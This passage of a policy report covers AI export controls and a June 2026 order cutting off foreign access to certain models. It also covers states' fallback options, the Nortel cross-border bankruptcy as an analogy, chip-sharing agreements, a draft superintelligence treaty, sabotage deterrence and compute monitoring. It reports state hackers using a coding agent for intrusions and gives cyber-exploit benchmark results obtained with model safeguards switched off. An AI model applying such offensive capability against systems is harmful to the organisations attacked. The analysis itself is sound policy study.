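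Lutnick cited a section of the 2018 export control statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern a factual basis, but says a worldwide licence requirement for every foreigner on these grounds has no precedent. Lutnick didn't identify any controlled item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use.

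The June letter went further than BIS's November rule on rented computing. BIS based that rule on its authority over chips that had been physically exported, and it still lets Chinese companies rent chips in the United States. With the June letter, BIS stopped Canadians from querying a model even if it ran entirely in the United States.

The November rule repealed the standing control on model weights, but BIS can still send is-informed letters, which can cover any item subject to American export law. A developer therefore has no published threshold to check before a release and can't rule out a letter afterwards. Such a letter would do little to restrict an open-weight model, because nobody can recall published weights.

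The courts may never rule on the order in the June letter. Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, did sue to have the order cancelled, but the government has since withdrawn it, so a judge may see little left to decide.

### Should a government have this power?

The best evidence that the government should have some power of this kind comes from Anthropic. In November 2025 it disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. The group needed only ordinary access to the model. If a released model is found to have a much more dangerous ability, a government may have to act within hours, which is too fast for ordinary rule-making.

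Amodei had asked for something similar in an essay published two days before the letter. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, he called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party". He wanted the government to be able to block models if this testing showed they were unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

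The June order was not based on a published standard or an independent test. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* complains that the administration bypassed its own review framework and used "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had". R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that all software has vulnerabilities that need patching, and that one more is not a national security crisis. CEPA, a transatlantic affairs think tank, says the shutdown hurt people who were using the models to defend computer systems.

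The Peterson Institute, an economic research institute in Washington, opposed the order on commercial grounds in July 2026, arguing that ad hoc controls on American models could help China, as Woodward and Rogoyski report. Foreign customers who fear a sudden cut-off have a reason to choose Chinese models, particularly ones they can download. France's president said publicly that Europe's governments could not rely on a model they might lose from one day to the next.

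Nationality is also a poor way to identify dangerous users, because state hackers can lie about where they come from while law-abiding users, such as a hospital in Lyon, lose access. The case for letting a government suspend a dangerous model for everyone after an independent test is therefore much better than the case for a licence that depends on the user's nationality.

### What states without frontier developers can do

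Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey in Britain, wrote their paper for states that depend on other countries' models. They conclude from the events of June that the producing state can withdraw access within days and without notice, even from its allies. They compare AI to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis, so Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States.

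They don't think most states can copy Galileo by training their own frontier models. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts, whereas Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts. They recommend combining cheaper measures. The costs below are their rough estimates.

| Option | Cost | What it protects against | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
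| Several suppliers, preferably from both the United States and China | Extra contracts and upkeep | One company or government cutting off access | Both governments can impose restrictions |
| Domestic data centres that run open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of a foreign service | The models may be weaker, and the chips are imported |
| Open-weight models adapted to national needs | Under $10 million per model | Neglect of local languages and fields | Somebody else has to publish the original model |
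| Testing centres and trained staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Misjudging what a model can do | Skilled people may emigrate |
| Agreements that guarantee access | Mostly diplomatic concessions | Sudden orders like the one in June | The producing state may break its promise |

Small states could also share computing centres. But Woodward and Rogoyski warn against neglecting basic security. They think spending money on fixing old weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords, would almost certainly give more protection today than spending it on training a model, because the AI attacks seen so far have mostly exploited those weaknesses.

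They see the remaining problem for a well-resourced country like Britain as mainly diplomatic. They want agreements with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. Their GPS example suggests that such promises only partly reassure governments, and an agreement would be most useful to a country that also had a working fallback.

The importance of the June shutdown can be overstated. It lasted less than three weeks, and American developers have a reason to lobby against another because they earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that the episode may be an aberration, but expect governments to reuse a tool that has worked once. A government can justify spending a hundred million dollars on a fallback if it thinks another shutdown is likely enough and knows the fallback is good enough to be worth having.

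### How well Kimi K3 could replace a lost model

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by the end of the month. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek-R1. A week later, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a joint test of its hacking capabilities. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the test in detail.

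The first test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, and measures how far a model gets in turning each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model. But it never reached the most serious stage, at which the attacker can run any code on the target machine. The best closed models reached that stage with about 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

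The other test was a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 got to step 17 and leading American models got to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven in ten for the strongest closed models.

For a state that has lost access to the best American models, Kimi K3 would therefore be a usable but clearly weaker replacement in cybersecurity. The gap could be smaller for ordinary customers than the scores suggest, because the testers switched off the American models' safeguards. Fable 5's customers get the model with its safeguards on, which block many requests about vulnerabilities. A trusted partner that lost Mythos 5 would notice a much bigger difference. The tests don't measure translation, office work or ordinary programming, for which a ministry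 might need a replacement more often.

Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI chips working together. If these were H200s at $25,000 to $40,000 each, they would cost $1.6 million to $2.6 million, and the eight servers holding them would draw about 80 kilowatts. Most governments could afford that, though serving a whole civil service would take many such sets.

In July, the United States reportedly considered restricting access to Chinese open-weight models, and 179 founders and companies signed a letter urging it not to limit publication itself. Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to keep their own copies of weights, because a government can close a download site as easily as a paid service. A stored copy would remain usable if US or Chinese policy changed, but it would not improve, and China could stop Moonshot from publishing the next version.

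## Nortel: how courts in several countries divided one company's assets

When a multinational company goes bankrupt, courts in several countries may each have power over part of it. Bankruptcy lawyers have long argued about whether each court should keep the assets it can reach or leave them all to one court. Governments that each control part of an AI company face a similar choice. In the well-documented collapse of Nortel, a Canadian maker of telecoms equipment, courts and creditors in several countries managed to divide the company's assets.

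### From the grab rule to cooperation

Under the oldest approach, which critics call the "grab rule", each court took the assets within its borders and paid creditors under its own law. Countries may disagree about which creditors to pay first, for example whether employees come before banks. Westbrook points out in *Priority Conflicts as a Barrier to Cooperation in Multinational Insolvencies* that this disagreement became a problem only when courts tried to cooperate.

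Jay Westbrook, a law professor at the University of Texas, is a leading advocate of universalism. In its pure form, universalism has one court in the company's home country administer all its assets worldwide under one law. That court can rescue the business or sell it whole. But every other state has to let a foreign judge dispose of property in its territory, and several attempts to agree on this by treaty failed, according to *A Model for International Bankruptcy* (2005).

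LoPucki (2000), in *The Case for Cooperative Territoriality in International Bankruptcy*, objects that nobody can say for certain where a multinational's home is. A company could therefore determine its creditors' rights by choosing where to file for bankruptcy. For example, it might move its head office to a country that favours banks over employees.

Under Lynn LoPucki's alternative, cooperative territoriality, each state's courts deal with the assets inside its borders and cooperate with other courts by agreement, for example on a joint sale. Creditors may then have to file claims in several countries. States also need agreements on assets that a company moves abroad shortly before it fails. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, its London administrators said it had moved about $8 billion to New York just before filing for bankruptcy.

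Universalists object that separate courts are unlikely to save a business that works only as a whole. Westbrook says most courts now accept a compromise called modified universalism, in which they cooperate to get as close as they can to a single worldwide proceeding. Courts can still refuse to cooperate if the foreign proceeding is unfair or discriminates against their own creditors.

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Cross-Border Insolvency, a template that a United Nations commission published in 1997, generally follows this approach. A court that recognises a bankruptcy case from the company's "centre of main interests" must halt most lawsuits and seizures against the company's local assets. It may then hand those assets over if local creditors have enough protection. *Coordinating Cross-Border Bankruptcy* argues that the Model Law will work because of these territorial safeguards. States choose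 whether to enact it. The United States did in 2005, but China had not by 2025. The Model Law also doesn't settle how to divide the assets, and it was written for single companies, not for groups like Nortel.

### Why courts or states race

Suppose a company is worth 100 whole and 60 in pieces, and two states each hold half of it. The grab rule wastes 40 because it breaks up the company. Whether cooperation can replace it depends on how much a state gains by seizing before the other does.

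| What the states do | If seizing first pays 45 | If seizing first pays 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 50 each | 50 each |
| Both seize | 30 each | 30 each |
| Only one seizes in time | 45 for it, 15 for the other | 55 for it, 5 for the other |

If seizing first yields 45, a state that trusts the other to hold back should hold back too, since 50 is better than 45. A state that expects the other to seize should also seize, since 30 is better than 15. If p is the probability that the other state holds back, holding back yields 50p + 15(1 − p) on average and seizing yields 45p + 30(1 − p). Holding back is better only if p is above 0.75, so mutual trust is enough to stop the race, but it has to be strong.

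If seizing first yields 55, each state does better by seizing, even if it is certain the other will hold back. It gains 5 if the other holds back and 25 if the other seizes. Both states therefore seize and get 30 each, though they know they could have had 50 each if both had held back. An agreement to prevent this would have to penalise seizure. With a reliable penalty of 10 for any seizure, each state would again hold back if it was more than 75 per cent sure that the other would.

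Under cooperative territoriality, each state holds its share of the assets and relies on agreements for everything else. The arrangement is therefore much easier to sustain when seizing first yields 45 than when it yields 55, unless someone can enforce the agreements.

### Sell first, divide later

On 14 January 2009 most of Nortel's companies filed for creditor protection in Canada, the United States and England. Nortel had been worth about $260 billion in 2000 and had employed nearly 100,000 people, according to the *Allocation Trial Opinion* of the US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware. Its laboratories in different countries worked on the same products, and none of the national companies could have carried on alone. By June the managers had given up on rescuing part of the business and decided to sell everything.

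The Canadian, American and European companies knew they would fight over the money. If they had fought before selling, the businesses would have lost value in the meantime. They therefore agreed in June 2009 to sell first and divide the proceeds later. The Ontario Superior Court of Justice's *Nortel Networks Corporation (Re)* (2015) sets out the main terms:

- The companies would cooperate in the sales, and no sale would have to wait for an agreement on shares.
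- The money would go into escrow, an account from which nobody could draw until all the sellers agreed or a judge decided.
- Companies with exclusive licences to Nortel's technology would give them up where a sale required it, and would count as sellers.
- The agreement would not affect anybody's claim to a share.

Each company could still refuse a sale that was bad for its creditors. The main American company also paid the main Canadian one $157 million to settle claims between them, because the Canadian company was running short of cash.

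Buyers paid about $3.3 billion for Nortel's business lines. About 7,000 patents and patent applications remained. Google opened the bidding for them at $900 million, and a consortium that included Apple, Microsoft and Ericsson bought them at auction in June 2011 for $4.5 billion. About $7.3 billion ended up in escrow accounts to be divided.

### Who had owned the patents

Judges could have sorted Nortel's patents by country, as they usually can with factories and warehouses, since each patent applies only in the country that granted it. This would not have settled who deserved the money, because engineers in several countries had developed the technology together and the consortium had paid one price for all of it.

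A contract that the companies signed in 2004, mainly for tax reasons, gave the Canadian company legal title to the technology. In return, the American, British, French and Irish companies got exclusive licences in their own territories. The Canadians said the proceeds from the patents were theirs because they held the title. The Americans wanted to divide the money largely by revenue, which was highest in the United States, while the Europeans said all the companies that had paid for the research jointly owned the technology.

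The Ontario court lists what each side proposed, in billions of dollars:

| Proposal by | For Canada | For the United States | For Europe, the Middle East and Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Canadian companies | 6.03 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| The American companies | 0.77 | 5.30 | 1.23 |
| The European companies | 2.32 | 3.64 | 1.33 |

Together they claimed about $12.7 billion for themselves out of a fund of $7.3 billion.

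Frank Newbould, the judge in Toronto, held that the contract applied only while Nortel was in business. He thought it would be unjust to give the Canadian company all the money from the patents just because it was their registered owner. Kevin Gross, the judge in Delaware, agreed that the contract did not settle how to divide the money, though he largely accepted the American interpretation of the licences. He also found that research spending and revenue were poor measures of the patents' value.

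The same confusion over ownership had earlier discouraged the companies from acting alone. The Canadian company could have sold its title, but the American company could then have sued the buyer for using the patents in the United States. The American company had no title to sell. Whichever company moved first would have had little to offer a buyer, so acting alone was worth even less than in the example where seizing first is worth 45.

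### Two judges and one formula

In 2014 the two courts held a joint trial by video link between Toronto and Wilmington, Delaware. The judges could talk to each other privately, but each had to reach his own decision. The European companies had to accept the result under the escrow agreements they had signed. On 12 May 2015 both judges published rulings that used the same formula for dividing the assets.

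Under the formula, each group of companies receives a share of the money equal to its share of all creditors' valid claims. If creditors have valid claims of 5 billion against the Canadian companies, 3 billion against the American ones and 2 billion against the European ones (invented figures), the Canadian companies get half the money.

A claim against more than one group counted only once. This hurt the American side. The main American company had guaranteed about $4 billion in bonds, but Canadian companies had issued nearly all of them, and these counted as claims on Canada. Each group kept the cash it already had and paid its own creditors under its own court's supervision.

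Gross refused to call this universalism. He also described the Model Law as "purely a proposal at this time", which is odd because his next sentence cited Chapter 15 of the American bankruptcy code, the American version of that law. The procedure was close to LoPucki's cooperative territoriality, since separate courts kept their own cases and cooperated by agreement, but the formula was closer to universalism because it ignored where the assets had been.

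The American side appealed, but the Ontario Court of Appeal refused to hear the case. Lexpert's *Nortel Networks reaches global settlement* credits that refusal with pushing the parties towards a settlement. They signed one in October 2016. The High Court in London approved it that November (Mondaq, *Nortel finally the ground breaking cross border bankruptcy settlement*), and the Canadian and American courts approved it at a joint hearing in January 2017 (Hughes Hubbard, *Firm Assists Nortel in Settlement of $7.3B Allocation Dispute*, 2017).

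Nortel Canada (2017) announced that it had received about $4.165 billion, or 57 per cent of the fund. This was far less than the Canadians had asked for but more than five times what the Americans had proposed to give them. About $3.1 billion remained for everyone else, so the American companies got well under the $5.3 billion they had wanted.

Financier Worldwide's *Nortel stakeholders reach $7.3bn settlement agreement* puts legal and professional fees at about $2 billion, more than a quarter of the amount in escrow. Those fees covered the whole bankruptcy, not only the fight over shares. The companies had cooperated well on the sales, but Newbould complained that their early success had "disintegrated" into litigation that destroyed value. He also wrote in his ruling that the trial would not have been possible without the trust he and Gross had developed.

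### If the assets were AI chips

Unlike Nortel's bondholders, many lenders to AI companies have a claim on particular assets. In 2023 CoreWeave, an American cloud company, borrowed $2.3 billion with its Nvidia chips as collateral, and in 2024 it arranged to borrow another $7.5 billion on similar terms. If such a borrower fails, the lender normally has first claim on the value of the chips.

Suppose an American bank has made a loan secured by chips in Johor and the operator goes bankrupt. American bankruptcy law covers a debtor's property anywhere in the world, but the bank would need a Malaysian court's help to get into the building. It would also have to find a buyer whom BIS accepts. The chips would lose value in the meantime, which gives the bank a reason to act before other creditors do.

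Aircraft lenders and leasing companies faced similar problems and got a treaty, the Cape Town Convention of 2001. It lets them record their claims in an international registry and take back a plane when the airline defaults. Russia joined the treaty in 2011. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, EU sanctions forced European leasing companies to end their Russian leases. Russia let its airlines re-register the planes at home and kept about 400 of them, despite the treaty.

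In 2023 a Russian insurer paid AerCap, the largest leasing company, about $645 million for 17 of the planes, but most of the planes stayed in Russia. The treaty worked while governments treated a repossession as a matter between a lender and an airline. Once the Russian government decided the country needed the planes, no foreign court could get them back. A similar treaty for AI chips would help banks with ordinary defaults, but it probably wouldn't stop a government that wanted the computing power for its own security.

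### Whether rival states could share like Nortel's creditors

Nortel's creditors wanted money, and the courts had no reason to object if creditors in other countries were paid well. The governments also did not want the assets for themselves. In 2009 Canada's industry minister saw no threat to national security in the sale of Nortel's main wireless business to Ericsson, a Swedish company, and declined to review it.

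Rival states care about what the other side gets. In the earlier example, seizing first yields 45. If each state subtracts from its own gain a fraction w of its rival's gain, holding back together is worth 50 − 50w to each, and seizing first is worth 45 − 15w. Seizing is better once w exceeds one seventh, so even a mild rivalry can turn a situation in which trust would have been enough into one that needs enforcement.

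Both states would still be better off if both held back, as long as w is below 1. At w = 1, a rival's gain hurts a state as much as its own gain helps, so the outcome is worth zero whether both hold back or both seize, and they have nothing to bargain over. Few relationships are always that hostile. The United States and China trade on a huge scale, but officials on either side may come close to seeing the most advanced chips this way.

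Nortel's companies also needed each other to sell anything. The same is partly true of chips, because a state that seizes a data centre still depends on deliveries from abroad. The threat of losing those deliveries works like the penalty in the example. It works less well against a state that already gets few deliveries or expects to lose them anyway, and it hardly works for model weights, which a state can keep using without the developer. But weights resemble Nortel's patents in that people in several countries may have helped create them, so a dispute over who should profit from them could be just as hard to settle.

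Escrow would be difficult too. Nortel's $7.3 billion could stay in an account during the eight-year dispute, but AI chips would lose most of their value in that time. Putting weights in escrow would achieve little if one of the parties had kept a copy. The parties could sell the chips and put the money in escrow, as the parties in the Nortel case did, but a state that wants computing power for its security would not be satisfied with a share of the money.

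All the main parties in the Nortel case had to obey the judges because they had money at stake in Canada or the United States. The two countries' courts were also used to respecting each other. When courts do not cooperate, they can issue contradictory orders, as those in Amsterdam and Dongguan did over Nexperia. In a dispute over security, the governments would be the claimants, and neither would be likely to let the other's judges decide.

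Some of the Nortel method could still be useful when states disagree about who gets the income from a data centre but not about who may use it. They could let a neutral operator keep the machines running, put the rent in escrow and argue about shares later, so that the chips earn money before they lose their value. If one state objects to the other's military using the chips, the states would first have to agree on which customers the operator may serve.

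## Agreements among some states on chips and compute

No treaty covers AI chips, data centres or model weights worldwide, and rivals are unlikely to agree on one soon. A group of friendly states can act faster, but their agreement will stop a race only if outsiders would lose by seizing or hoarding chips, or if the members can prevent them from doing so.

### Pax Silica

The main existing arrangement is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on the supply chains behind AI. Seven countries signed its founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the UAE signed next, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announced the EU's signature in June, and ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August. Taiwan,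 the home of TSMC, attended the launch as a guest.

NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprints the declaration. The signatories "encourage" joint projects in chips, minerals, energy and AI models, and want data centres free from the control of "countries or entities of concern". They come closest to a promise about chips when they say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the technology that AI needs. The declaration doesn't define a trusted partner, mention any quantity of chips, set penalties or provide a way to settle disputes. The signatories also don't rule out blocking or requisitioning each other's chips.

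Ten of them signed a second text, the San Francisco Declaration, on 15 November 2026. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain. The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), describes the technologies and infrastructure that the ten want to protect and calls protecting them "a shared endeavor". It proposes five working groups, including one on supply-chain security hubs. Signatories are to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies", so each keeps its own export rules. This is close to cooperative territoriality, but unlike these states, Nortel's companies had signed binding contracts that judges could enforce.

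So far Pax Silica has mainly produced more documents. By August, 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the statement commits them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The Philippines plans a 1,620-hectare industrial hub north of Manila, which would be the first Pax Silica site. *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026) reports that the country expected to join before the end of 2026, but opponents fear that the hub will displace farming and fishing communities. The working groups may still write firmer commitments.

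### Singapore signed and still needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its rule on rented computing on the same day that Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, which got no exemption despite being a founding signatory of Pax Silica. BIS can add more countries to the list, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The UAE, also a signatory, got easier terms by bargaining separately and helping in the war with Iran. Signing doesn't seem to have decided how either country was treated.

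Singapore's ministries said they were exploring how to arrange "trusted access for Singapore companies", according to The Business Times' *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*. They had endorsed almost the same phrase in the Pax Silica declaration a year earlier.

The practical damage may be small for now. The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge* reports that Singtel, Singapore's largest telecoms company, has installed chips for 4 of the 6 megawatts planned for its AI cloud and expects little effect. Its customers are mostly public bodies and research agencies. But it will need a licence for more chips, a requirement from which its American competitors are largely exempt.

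Singapore has also received little help from the United States on enforcement. In CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, the minister Josephine Teo says that Singapore sought information from Supermicro, the American server maker, for the Megaspeed investigation, got very little, and told its American counterparts about the difficulty. Chen writes in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* that requests to the Justice Department and the FBI went unanswered. Teo acknowledged that there may be good reasons for the silence. Neither declaration entitles Singapore to a reply.

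Chen, a researcher at a Singapore university, concludes that the United States is increasingly willing to act alone on chips, even when this harms its partners. He also quotes Jacob Helberg, the American official who runs Pax Silica, as wanting Singapore to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres". Membership of Pax Silica may therefore help Singapore negotiate better terms, but does not entitle it to chips.

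### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would penalise states for staying out. It draws on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and may share in civilian nuclear technology. An International AI Agency would check how each state regulates the most advanced AI, and states without a certified regulatory system could not import state-of-the-art chips.

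To qualify, a state would have to make developers notify it before very large training runs, protect their models from theft, report on their data centres and share the results of safety tests. Belfield expects the agency to grow out of cooperation among allies, starting with the network of government AI safety institutes in the United States, Britain, Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and Europe. Another state could then get chips by adopting similar rules. He would begin with a register that gives each chip a unique number, add random audits and a record of every transfer, and build controls into the hardware later.

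The agreement is meant to deal with compute havens, states that host large data centres but don't regulate what developers train in them. A developer could run a dangerous training job in a haven and bring the finished weights home as a file. The members' rules would then be little stronger than the haven's. Each member therefore has a security reason to deny chips to the haven, and its regulated companies have a commercial reason to support the denial.

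Chip suppliers would have an interest in selling to a rich haven, because it would be a good customer. Belfield's best reason for thinking that a refusal to supply one could last is that few companies would have to cooperate. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

The nuclear precedent is less encouraging about whether suppliers would apply their rules to political partners. Supplier states had generally refused nuclear exports to countries that did not accept full inspections, but in 2008, at Washington's urging, they made an exception for India, which had tested nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT. A compute haven that was also a valuable ally might well get a similar exemption.

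Belfield admits that his case depends on compute continuing to drive AI progress. It would be much weaker if larger training runs stopped paying off, if better algorithms greatly reduced the need for chips, or if developers could spread training over many small sites. He also expects the institutions to take years or decades to build.

Another weakness has appeared since Belfield described regulation of frontier AI as American policy. Trump has revoked the order behind much of that regulation and ruled out mandatory licensing. The United States would now have trouble demanding a certified system from other countries, because it has no comparable federal system of its own.

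### When a state gains by staying out

In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model how companies exploit differences between states' laws. A government first regulates conduct on its own territory. Companies then comply, leave the market, or move the regulated activity to a laxer state while still serving customers in the first state. Finally, the government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law abroad, as the United States did with the CLOUD Act.

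In this model, the laxer state has a reason to keep its rules weak, because a company that saves money by moving there can share the savings with it through jobs, taxes or exports. Lancieri and colleagues cite Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation while other EU countries bore some of the costs.

The model is about companies and regulators, but it can be extended to a chip agreement. Suppose a developer gains G by training in a state without safeguards, and moving there costs it M. It moves only if G is larger than M. The host receives a share s of the difference. By staying outside the agreement, however, the host risks losing chips worth L to it, with a probability q that the members really do refuse to supply it. Staying out pays if:

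s(G − M) > qL

Suppose, with invented figures, that the developer gains $500 million, moving costs $200 million, and the host gets half of the remainder, $150 million. If losing the chips would cost the host $1 billion, it gains by staying out only if it thinks the chance of being refused chips is below 15 per cent. If the loss would be only $200 million, it gains as long as it thinks that chance is below 75 per cent. A club of suppliers can therefore deter a state that needs many imported chips from staying out even if its threat is not very credible, but it needs a very credible threat to deter a state that needs few.

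This is a serious problem for an agreement aimed at China, because exclusion would deprive China of relatively little that it hasn't already lost or refused. A reliable penalty can stop a race to seize, but the members of a chip agreement could impose one more easily on Malaysia than on China, their main rival.

Lancieri and colleagues also explain that physical goods are easier to regulate than digital ones because a government can seize goods at the border and local police can act against a company with a large, immovable asset. With AI, members can stop chips on their way to a haven. Once a data centre is running there, however, only the haven's police can reach it, and the weights can leave over the internet. A haven that joined the agreement, filled its data centres with chips and then withdrew could keep training models for a while.

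Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation, perhaps among clubs of states with similar interests. They also think the main bottleneck in AI is likely to shift from computing capacity to high-quality data. If that happens, L in the formula would shrink and any agreement based on chips would be much less effective.

### A treaty with both rivals inside

One way to deal with a powerful outsider is to include it in the agreement. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is a Californian group that thinks AI much more capable than humans could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which aims to stop anyone from building such an AI until people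 know how to do it safely.

The draft limits both the size of training runs and the number of chips outside supervision:

- Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations.
- Developers would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations in advance, and inspectors could monitor them.
- Further training of an existing model would have a lower limit, of 10^23 operations.
- Owners would register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep it at a declared, monitored site.

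Under these limits, models already in use would remain available, but developers could not legally train a new one on the scale of DeepSeek V3, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. (This figure uses a common estimate of six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.) Belfield puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10^25 operations, 20 times the threshold for the ban.

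The limit of 16 chips follows fairly naturally from the ban, because sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations. The owner of two eight-chip servers therefore poses little danger, unless many such owners secretly connect their machines. The limit comes to about 253,000 TPP, roughly a fiftieth of what the American rule of November 2026 lets a Chinese company rent without a licence.

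However, the same number of operations produces a better model each year. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes five years to train on 16 chips today would take less than eight months on the same chips two years from now. The draft therefore also restricts research that would advance towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. Inspectors would find this restriction much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because researchers can develop ideas anywhere.

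Because neither rival would trust the other, the draft provides for inspections of the declared sites, monitoring of chip factories and checks on what the chips are doing. Concentrating the chips makes this practical, but also makes them easier to seize. The sites would be on members' territory, and a host government that left the treaty would already know where all the big clusters were. When North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, it kept the nuclear facilities it had built. A state leaving the chip treaty could likewise keep the chips on its territory, including foreign-owned ones.

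The draft's most controversial provisions concern states that have not joined. Members would first try sanctions, trade restrictions and appeals to the UN Security Council. If they had credible evidence that someone was about to build a superintelligence anyway, they could take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on the hardware. The draft would allow these actions against both members and non-members.

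A treaty can't take away a non-member's rights, though, and the UN Charter generally forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, arguing that Iraq would use it to make nuclear weapons, the Council unanimously condemned the attack. The MIRI researchers could answer that the threat of extinction justifies unusual measures, but a government that doesn't share their view of the danger would see this as a plan by two great powers to take its computers.

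If the United States and China both joined and kept their promises, the draft would do more to stop a race than either Pax Silica or Belfield's agreement. The paper proposing it concedes that the political will for it doesn't exist. In the meantime, some people expect rivals to restrain each other without a treaty.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. It argues that no great power would let a rival gain permanent dominance through AI. It would first sabotage the rival's project by spying on it, corrupting its training runs, attacking its power supply or, in the extreme, bombing its data centres. If each state knows this, none should dare to seek such dominance. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured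 AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

As well as relying on fear, they want governments to make clear which acts would provoke which responses, and to build large data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want chips tracked closely to keep them from terrorists and rogue states.

A state that can't seize a foreign data centre may still be able to wreck it, as Iran did in the Gulf. A state that captured a rival's chips would also have to expect an attack on them, which lowers the value of seizing them first.

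Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, questioned the nuclear comparison within weeks. A state deters a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards. With AI, it would have to strike before the danger materialised, based on a guess about a rival's progress. A wrong guess would start a needless conflict, but waiting for certainty might leave it too late to act.

Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, added that governments may not be able to see enough to make a good guess. DeepSeek surprised many people in early 2025, and improved algorithms don't show up in satellite photographs. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, argued that the line a rival must not cross would have to be well short of superintelligence, and that rivals would need ways to verify that nobody had crossed it.

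Sabotage may also achieve too little. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium. A developer with copies of its weights in several countries could recover from the loss of one site, though not quickly if it needed 100,000 chips in one place.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in September 2025 that deterrence has never required perfect information or perfectly clear limits. Large AI projects employ many people and are hard to keep secret from foreign spies. Governments could also watch for a particular step, such as an attempt to hand AI research over entirely to AI systems. This reply is convincing for very large projects but less so for small, efficient ones.

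The bigger problem is that threatening sabotage encourages the behaviour it is supposed to prevent. A state that fears sabotage has reason to hide its chips, put them underground or finish its project before anyone notices, and each of these makes its rival more nervous. Deterrence may still gain time, but it would be safer if each rival could check what the other was doing. Both proposed agreements also need such checks.

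### How members could check on each other

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classifies 20 technical methods of supervising compute by how ready they are. A "near-term" method needs engineering but no fundamental research. A method that "requires R&D" is plausible but lacks a working prototype. The table gives the paper's ratings for monitoring methods.

| Method | Rating | Main weakness |
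|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' usage and billing records | Usable now | They don't cover companies' own machines or combine data from several providers |
| Software that recognises AI training | Usable now if the provider cooperates, near-term otherwise | Nobody has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
| Checks on customers' identity | Near-term | Customers can divide their work among providers |
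| Measuring electricity use | Usable now for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI | Climate models and other heavy computing look similar |
| Counters inside the chip | Requires R&D | No working prototype |

The software in the second row correctly recognised AI training 95 per cent of the time in tests where nobody was trying to fool it. Ansari found no published rate of false alarms for the electricity method. Without one, an inspector would have a hard time using that method to accuse China.

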